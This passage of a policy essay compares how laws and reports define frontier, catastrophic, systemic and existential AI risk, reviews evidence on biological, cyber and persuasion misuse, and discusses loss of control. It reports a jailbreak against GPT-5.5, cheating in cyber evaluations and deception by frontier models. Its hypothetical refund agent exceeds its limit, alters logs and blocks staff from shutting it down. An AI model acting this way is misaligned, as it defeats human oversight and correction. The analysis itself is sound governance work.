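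None of the 2023 definitions specifies how much worse a harm has to be. Anderljung and colleagues admit that they don't know where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The result also depends on which older tools the newest model is compared with. Suppose a criminal uses the newest model to write a fraudulent email that a free model from the previous year would have written equally well. The newest model's extra capability added nothing, so the fraud doesn't meet the condition, even though the model is at the frontier. If the comparison is with a world without AI, the same fraud might meet it.

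### The objection to the word "frontier"

Some critics object to the term whatever its definition. Gina Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024), argue that talk of a frontier gave American settlers a "permission structure" by presenting other people's land as empty and making it look like progress to take it. In their view, the same language now excuses AI companies that treat rules and other people's property as obstacles.

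The main comparison Schneier and Sanders make is with the California gold rush. Miners trespassed on public land in the 1840s, yet the authorities let them stake private claims to the minerals and even use the water. Schneier and Sanders see a parallel in companies that train models on copyrighted work without a tested legal right to do so. They also cite the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process training data, some of it extremely violent. They argue that a frontier seems to promise growth without harm because the harm falls on other people.

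The parallels are uncomfortable, but they don't show that the word "frontier" led companies to use cheap labour and free data. Companies had strong commercial reasons to do so whatever anybody called their models. The essay is more persuasive in suggesting that the word may draw officials' attention to unknown future risks and away from people already affected. Low pay and the use of copyrighted work are harms of building AI today, and neither fits easily under misuse or loss of control.

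Defenders of the term can reply that governments have used it to demand more of companies, not to let them ignore the rules. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, states that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The term also suits some purposes better than the alternatives. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* finds it very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not cover only those models. "General-purpose AI" is the obvious substitute, but Anderljung and colleagues avoided it because the EU AI Act and other legislation already use it, and because they wanted to refer to a smaller group of models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* notes Helfrich's criticism but keeps the term, using the British definition.

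The difficulties with the boundary would remain under a new name. A legislature that preferred "advanced AI" to "frontier AI" would still have to decide whether last year's best model counts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, although the choice of definition can affect whether a law is enforceable.

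## How frontier risk differs from catastrophic, existential, systemic and emerging risk

Writers on AI policy often use "frontier" alongside other labels for serious risks. The title of a 2025 paper on legal liability for AI developers, *Catastrophic Liability: Managing Systemic Risks in Frontier AI Development*, combines it with "catastrophic" and "systemic".

The five labels describe different aspects of a risk. Since 2023, officials have mostly used "frontier" to describe where a risk comes from. "Catastrophic" describes how much harm would follow, and "existential" describes whether humanity could ever recover. "Systemic" traditionally refers to damage to a whole system, such as a country's banks, and "emerging" refers to how new a risk is and how much evidence there is for it.

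Legislators have blurred these distinctions by defining other terms with reference to the most advanced models. Under California law, a catastrophic risk has to involve a frontier model, and under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Both terms are therefore narrower in these laws than in ordinary use.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

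California's law SB 53 puts figures on the word. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or if damage to property or loss of it could exceed $1 billion, in a single incident. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and that a developer's work on a frontier model contribute materially to the harm. During the incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

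- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the harm figures and also involves one of the three listed kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law, *California's SB 53*, presents the harm figures and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". That reading would wrongly count the chance that a model might escape its developer's control without causing harm as a catastrophic risk.

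The law excludes information that anyone could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Falls in share value don't count as property losses, so an incident that cut a company's market value by $5 billion and did no other damage would not reach the threshold.

The condition about human oversight can also exclude attacks that people direct. Suppose a criminal gang directs every step of an attack on a power company, using a frontier model to write the code, and 100 people die. On a plain reading, the attack had human supervision, so it doesn't fit the second kind of conduct. It would fall outside the definition unless the model also evaded somebody's control.

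Under California's law, a catastrophic risk is always a risk from a frontier model, which the law identifies by the amount of computation used in training. This is reasonable in a law about AI developers, and the definition applies only "for purposes of this chapter". But the legislators wrote in their findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation.

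SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" twice. The whistleblower provisions use "foundation model" where the main definition uses "frontier model". An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected when reporting a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the safety framework the company must publish doesn't have to cover that model.

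New York's legislators adopted California's main definition, that of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul that brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. The amended text from the New York State Senate supports this, with the same figures, three kinds of conduct and exclusion for share prices. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

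The RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) dates to January 2026. New York has already opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Existential risk

An incident that killed 51 people would pass the Californian threshold, although that is only about one person in 160 million worldwide. Existential risk, by contrast, concerns harm to humanity as a whole. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes existential risks as those that threaten human existence, or that could cause the "durable disempowerment" of humanity or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

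An existential risk differs from other terrible risks because its harm would be permanent. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst disasters in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Barrett and colleagues class economic collapse and authoritarian control as large-scale harms that fall short of extinction. By their definition, either could still become existential if people could never recover from it.

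Most existential risks would also meet California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, but not all would, so existential risk is not simply the most severe kind of catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Humanity could in principle lose control of its future over several decades without any single incident that killed 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. That would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

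A danger can be existential whatever its source. A large enough asteroid would qualify, but most possible uses of a frontier AI model would not. Permanence is also hard to use as a legal test, because nobody can check in advance that a loss would be permanent. Neither SB 53 nor the list of definitions in the EU AI Act contains the word "existential".

### The two meanings of systemic risk

Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before AI developers had to consider it. In 2009, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board defined it in a joint report to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, according to *Systemically Important Banks*. The IMF's summary of the report defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system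 and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy", meaning production, jobs and trade outside finance.

The IMF's summary adds that the definition rests on negative externalities, or costs that a failing institution imposes on others, so size alone is a poor guide to systemic risk. A large bank might lose $1 billion of its shareholders' money and still make every payment on time. A much smaller company that processes payments for every bank in the country could do more damage by failing for a day.

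The three institutions offered no formula for finding such companies. BIS's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* warns that the assessments need considerable judgement and that their results will vary over time and with the state of the economy.

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products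 on a model.

Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense is closer to frontier AI risk than to systemic risk in finance because, like frontier AI risk, it depends on what the leading models can do. However, a harm can be a frontier AI risk if a leading model merely makes it worse, whereas the Act's phrase "specific to" suggests that less capable models would not pose the risk at all. The Act also requires a significant impact on the EU market but gives no figure for "significant", so its threshold is less exact than California's.

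The act also has a "high-risk" category, which has little to do with either kind of systemic risk. *Catastrophic Liability* explains that this label depends mainly on what a system is for, such as education, employment or law enforcement. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it uses no leading model.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the definition in Article 3(65). They point out that large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false output can cause widespread disruption whether or not it comes from one of the most advanced models. They also argue that a definition based on the abilities of single models contradicts decades of research in finance, where scholars look at how institutions affect one another. On their account, a systemic failure can come from a single model that many organisations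 use, from several models that fail together, or from AI built into large platforms or public institutions.

They are right that the act uses an established term in an unusual way. It is harder to say whether this also leaves people less protected. A developer can test what its model can do before release, but it may not know how many banks or hospitals will come to depend on it. Financial supervisors also already have rules for banks. The EU's drafters could reasonably have left some failures to other laws, although that works only if somebody enforces those laws with AI in mind.

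One such law, the EU's Digital Services Act, uses "systemic risk" in another sense. It lists the risks that online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must address, including illegal content and harm to elections. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does. They also report criticism that the lack of a core definition leaves the interpretation of the term open to political pressure.

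### Emerging risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so its scope is defined by both the timing of a risk and its source. In ordinary use, a risk is emerging if it is new or growing and the evidence is still incomplete, whatever its cause. A new strain of wheat disease could be an emerging risk without any connection to AI.

In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer lists early signs of deception and cheating by frontier models among the new findings. A risk can therefore be emerging before it has seriously harmed anyone, but it does not have to be hypothetical. According to Transformer, the report also covers deepfakes and real cyberattacks, both of which already have victims.

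Incomplete evidence also makes some familiar definitions hard to apply. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody can calculate the probability or size of the bad outcomes. This is close to the World Economic Forum's older idea of a frontier risk. A new type of fraud with well-measured losses would be an emerging risk but not a frontier risk in the Forum's sense.

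### Four cases

The definitions apply to risks, so an official would normally use them before any harm had occurred. To compare the definitions, suppose somebody has foreseen these four events and wants to classify each one.

A technician at a laboratory that uses no AI catches a known virus through a torn glove. The outbreak kills 200 people.

An untrained attacker gets expert-level guidance that only a leading model could provide, then uses it to make and release a new pathogen. The pathogen kills 5,000 people.

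**A shared error at banks.** Forty banks check payments with the same older model, whose training used far less computation than the Californian threshold. After a faulty update, the model blocks legitimate payments at all forty banks on the same day. Companies cannot pay wages or suppliers, and losses reach $2 billion.

In one hypothetical case, someone uses a leading general-purpose model three days before an election to fake a video of a candidate confessing to a crime. Older tools could not have made the video convincing.

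| Definition | Laboratory accident | Pathogen made with a model's help | Shared error at banks | Faked election video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk (World Economic Forum sense) | Probably not: experts have records of the virus and of similar accidents | Yes: the likelihood is unknown | Possibly: there may be too little experience to estimate the likelihood | Possibly: the effect on the vote may be unknown |
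| Frontier AI risk | No: no AI model | Yes: the attack depended on a leading model | No: the cause is a fault in an older model | Yes: only a leading model could make the fake |
| California's harm figures alone | Yes: more than 50 deaths | Yes: more than 50 deaths | Depends on how much of the $2 billion counts as loss of property | No: no deaths, injuries or property damage |
| Catastrophic risk (full definition in SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | No: no frontier model | Yes: enough deaths, and expert-level help with a biological weapon | No: no frontier model, and a mistaken block is not on the list of conduct | No: the harm is below the figures |
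| Existential risk | No: humanity recovers | No, unless the outbreak caused a permanent collapse | No: the economy recovers | No: humanity is not at stake |
| Systemic risk (EU sense) | No: no general-purpose AI model | Probably: the danger is specific to the most advanced models and could spread through products built on them | No: the danger is not specific to the most advanced models | Possibly: society may suffer, but one video may not show a risk that spreads at scale |
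| Systemic risk (financial sense) | No: the financial system still works | No: the harm does not start with a financial failure | Yes: payments stop and the wider economy suffers | No: the financial system still works |
| Emerging risk (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | No: no AI model | Yes: Transformer notes the report's emphasis on new biological weapons | Probably not: the cause is wide adoption, not frontier capability | Yes: the report covers deepfakes |

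A risk can be catastrophic without being a frontier AI risk, and vice versa. The laboratory accident is catastrophic by California's figures but has no connection to frontier AI, the election video is a frontier AI risk but falls far short of catastrophic, and only the pathogen is clearly both.

Some of these answers would change with a single fact. If the attacker could have found much the same guidance on an ordinary website, that guidance would no longer make the pathogen a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even with 5,000 people dead. If a free tool from several years earlier could have produced the video, the video would no longer be a frontier AI risk, and probably not a systemic risk in the EU sense either, although the harm to the voters would be the same. The Digital Services Act could also apply if the video spread on a very large platform, whichever tool had produced it.

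The classification of the banks' error depends less on which model they used. If they had used the newest model, the error would still not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because wrongly blocking payments is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. It would probably not be a frontier AI risk either, since an older model could have had the fault that caused the harm. It is a systemic risk in the financial sense because so many banks depended on one supplier.

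A bank that treated the two kinds of systemic risk as the same could make an expensive mistake. Suppose its risk officer asks the supplier whether the payment model carries systemic risk, and the supplier correctly replies that it doesn't under the AI Act. The officer takes this as an assurance about financial stability and cancels a planned backup system. But the supplier's answer was about the model's capabilities, not how many other banks used it or whether they could make payments without it.

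If the other 39 banks received the same answer and acted on it, none of them would have a backup on the day of the faulty update. The officer should have asked how many banks relied on the model and what they would do if it failed. The answer would also need regular checking, because a model used by only two banks one year may be used by forty the next, even if its capabilities haven't changed. A financial supervisor is better placed than any single bank to track how many banks use a model.

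## Catastrophic misuse: the least disputed member

Almost every list of frontier AI risks includes catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber attack. The British government chose misuse as one of the two topics for Bletchley, and California's legislators included weapons and cyberattacks in their definition of catastrophic risk. Britain's Turing Institute counts cyberattacks and chemical and biological misuse among its five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

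The argument for including it has four premises:

1. Some attacks could cause mass harm.
2. Lack of skill now holds back many people who might attempt one.
3. Frontier models can supply that skill.
4. Safeguards at the developer can reduce the danger.

If safeguards did not work, misuse would still be a frontier AI risk, but rules for developers would do little about it.

Hardly anybody disputes that some attacks could cause mass harm, but how likely they are is much less clear. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rate the evidence for ordinary misuse as strong because many frauds and cyberattacks have been recorded. Officials can infer very little from a long record of voice-cloning fraud, however, about the chance of an engineered pandemic. For catastrophic risks, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rely mainly on capability tests and expert judgement, such as an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues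 on AI Safety that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In its simplest form, it is the change in the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the harm:

marginal risk = (probability with the model − probability without it) × harm

In an invented example, a new model raises the annual chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and the attack would kill 100,000 people. The marginal risk is 2/10,000 × 100,000, or 20 expected deaths a year. If the model instead tripled a chance of 1 in a million, the marginal risk would be 0.2 expected deaths a year. Trials with volunteers can estimate how much a model improves people's performance, but they can't produce a marginal risk on their own because nobody has a reliable figure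 for the starting probability. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change the harm an attack would cause. If the model also made the attack deadlier, an analyst would have to calculate the expected harm with and without it and subtract.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that used a rival's model as the baseline. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with help from Beam, the company's new model, and the others with help from Kimi K3, a model already available. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

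Comparing a new model with its rivals makes sense for a single release, because an attacker could still use Kimi K3 if Beam were withheld. But the comparison can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after the fifth model the chance would be about 2.5 times what it was at the start.

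### Whether novices lack skill, and whether models supply it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on both questions, conducted in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

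The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.76).

Although the internet-only group had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, 93% did not finish, which supports the premise about skill. But 55% grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Experts may therefore overestimate some of the barriers.

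There is some evidence that models supply the missing skill, but it is weaker. Among participants with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, and they did so about six days sooner than those without it. Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

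Hong and colleagues sized their trial on the expectation that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, the trial was too small, with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that there was no difference.

Other limits could make the study overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, so even those who finished were far from being able to carry out an attack. But the models date from mid-2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models and more practised users might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Two of the funders, including the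 Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

Experiments on computers produce much larger effects. The comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes the following (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

| Study | Participants | Setting | Result |
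|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Web search, with or without a model | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Physical laboratory | No evidence that the model helped |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Physical laboratory | Leaned towards the AI group, but too small to tell |
| Novice study, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer only | 4.16 times the accuracy with AI |
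| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Physical laboratory | No significant difference on the main measure |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that models may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so they were unlikely to detect such an effect.

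Some of the likelier attackers may be trained scientists rather than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This is the company's own account, and "could support" does not establish what the scientists intended. But if trained people are among the likelier attackers, officials also need to know how much a model speeds up people who already have the skills.

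### What developers conclude about biology

MCNAIR notes in a review on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons. This assessment goes well beyond what Hong and colleagues found, but the two are compatible because Anthropic is judging newer models and must decide on safeguards before conclusive evidence exists.

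Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. In November 2026 the company decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached it. The system card, a developer's published safety assessment of a model, includes an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants judged that they could not have finished the exercise within 16 hours without the model, but no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic does not specify what score would have changed it. The objection is fair, because outsiders cannot check the decision without knowing where the threshold is.

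OpenAI rates its GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk. Its tests have moved towards expert work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which a model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. A good score would suggest that the model could help researchers choose promising experiments, but it would not show that anybody could build a weapon with it.

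### How far safeguards reduce the danger

Developers can restrict what a model does for users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Developers can also monitor accounts, which is presumably how Anthropic found the scientists it blocked.

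Determined users can get around such measures. According to The Decoder, AISI testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how effective the final version was.

Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to about 57% in early November 2026. Before the change, legitimate researchers could not get answers to most of these questions.

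Open-weight models largely escape such controls. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. One remedy is to remove hazardous material from the training data. AISI found that this worked for open protein models, but that further training might undo it. The research organisation RAND, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, including screening for the precursors of weapons. Developers' safeguards therefore make misuse harder and delay it, but part of the protection has to come from elsewhere.

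### Why cyber attack fits less neatly

Evidence that models can supply skill is stronger for cyber attacks than for biology. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same work would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

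The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about well-defended systems. In July it also reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the scores warrant some caution.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to the overview, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in November that models could not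 yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target, but they cited OpenAI's July assessment of GPT-5.6, and Astra may already have made that statement out of date.

Despite this, cyber attack fits the category awkwardly. It was common long before frontier AI, and older models are enough for much of it. Criminals were already using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials in April 2025, according to an FBI warning cited by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The newest model's marginal risk for such impersonation is close to zero, however large the total losses are.

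Defenders benefit too. Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software in under a month, some of them over twenty years old, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). Whether the model raises or lowers the overall risk depends on whether software companies repair such flaws, and customers install the repairs, before attackers exploit them. Defense is slower in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

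The Paris Peace Forum says traditional cybersecurity specialists treat AI as "a risk of degree rather than kind". It finds no shared baseline for how much AI changes what an attacker can do, so nobody can calculate the marginal risk. Yet more than a hundred researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 put cyber misuse ahead of biosecurity in their list of risks for policymakers, citing a steep rise in incidents and a sudden gain in capability.

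Severity is a workable way to separate catastrophic misuse from other misuse. An attack that shut down hospitals or electricity across a region would qualify if a frontier model made it possible, but the theft of a shop's customer records would not. Attacks that AI agents carry out without human instruction are a separate problem, loss of control.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Large-scale persuasion is the most disputed candidate for the category, although the capability is well documented. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those after a non-political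 chat.

AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They were still less persuasive than the AI after the same system coached them.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell which claims were false. A dishonest campaign would therefore lose little persuasive power by making inaccurate claims.

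In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, which few campaigns could get voters to do. The opinion effects are also changes on an agreement scale, not changes in votes.

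The evidence that AI outperforms skilled people is stronger for persuasion than for biology, where models have yet to show a clear benefit to novices in the lab. There is less support for the premises that persuasion could cause mass harm and that this would take a frontier model. Nobody has shown that a chatbot campaign caused a catastrophe, and any damage to a democracy would probably build up over many conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which facts mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual, although other researchers have found that tailoring helps. If size matters little, a cheap older model could achieve much of the same effect.

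Sources differ on whether to include manipulation and disinformation. The Turing Institute includes "democratic instability" among its five threats and warns of increasingly personalised influence campaigns. Anderljung and colleagues gave tailored disinformation as an example of a dangerous capability in 2023, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh place false and misleading content under "information integrity", separate from both misuse and catastrophic risk. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but not on persuasion. California's definition of catastrophic risk also omits persuasion.

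## Loss of control: what is meant and whether it belongs

If an AI agent attacks a computer network without being told to, officials call this loss of control, not misuse. They also use the term for situations that look nothing like an attack.

Official definitions of loss of control cover different combinations of resistance to correction, handover and contained accidents. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent approve refunds of up to €100. The agent resists correction if it starts paying out more, then alters the logs and blocks the staff who try to switch it off. A handover occurs if the agent behaves perfectly, but the retailer dismisses everyone who knew how to handle refunds and can no longer take the job back. A contained accident occurs if the agent pays out €1,000 once and an employee revokes its access the same afternoon.

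### What the definitions include

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the Bletchley summit, describes both handover, in which people give important decisions to AI systems under economic and geopolitical pressure, and resistance, in which systems actively increase their own influence. Handover can make resistance easier, because a system that already makes many decisions would more easily gain further influence. Summit participants also discussed handover, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November* (2023) record the view that people should keep some decisions away from AI systems altogether.

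The declaration that governments endorsed at Bletchley is narrower than the discussion paper. In the passage quoted by the House of Lords Library, it refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The word "unintended" excludes a system that somebody deliberately builds to escape control, which the discussion paper includes.

Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition. In their 2026 report, people have lost control only if general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their chapter covers resistance and sets handover aside in a footnote. It also distinguishes these scenarios from current cases of unintended AI behavior, so a contained accident doesn't qualify. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global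 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. The new wording is slightly broader because it includes cases where a clear path exists but would be extremely costly.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of loss of control used by Bengio and colleagues because it covers only catastrophic and existential cases, which need a different kind of emergency response. This is sensible for emergency planners, but it also excludes the smaller events they might learn from.

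The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, doesn't require a loss of control to be lasting. It refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Staff who can stop a model only nine times out of ten have arguably lost that ability. The code treats difficulty of reversal as a contributor to systemic risk, not an essential feature. It also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, which would include some contained accidents. The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

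Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, used the term without defining it when she told the Paris meeting of 9 November 2026 that loss of control and cyberattacks were new security challenges, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. The Japanese outlet ASCII (2026), which reproduced her post about the meeting, defined loss of control as a situation in which an AI system evades monitoring and shutdown and people find it extremely hard to regain control. This is close to the definition used by Bengio and colleagues. Japan did not join the meeting's joint text. Although a tester could not work from an undefined phrase, it is convenient in diplomacy because governments that disagree about handovers and accidents can all use it.

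| Source | Resistance | Handover | Contained accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned as a separate case |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, set aside in a footnote | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Yes | Yes | No, because people can regain control |
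| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Yes | Unclear: the causes it lists mostly concern the model's behaviour | Arguably, or as a near miss |
| Takaichi's statement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Many of these texts also leave "control" undefined, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes. The paper adds that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, if a faulty AI system disabled the control room of an electricity network, neither people nor the AI system would control the network.

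### The argument for including it

An AI system's resistance to human control fits the category of frontier AI risk better than many cyberattacks do. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures to resist in this way. Ordinary older software can't do these things, so the baseline in a marginal-risk calculation is close to zero and nearly all of the risk comes from advanced models.

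The possible harm is also unusually hard to undo. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on power-seeking systems because it would be harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable. Waiting for the first serious accident before writing rules, as governments can with most technologies, is a bad plan if the harm from that accident might be permanent.

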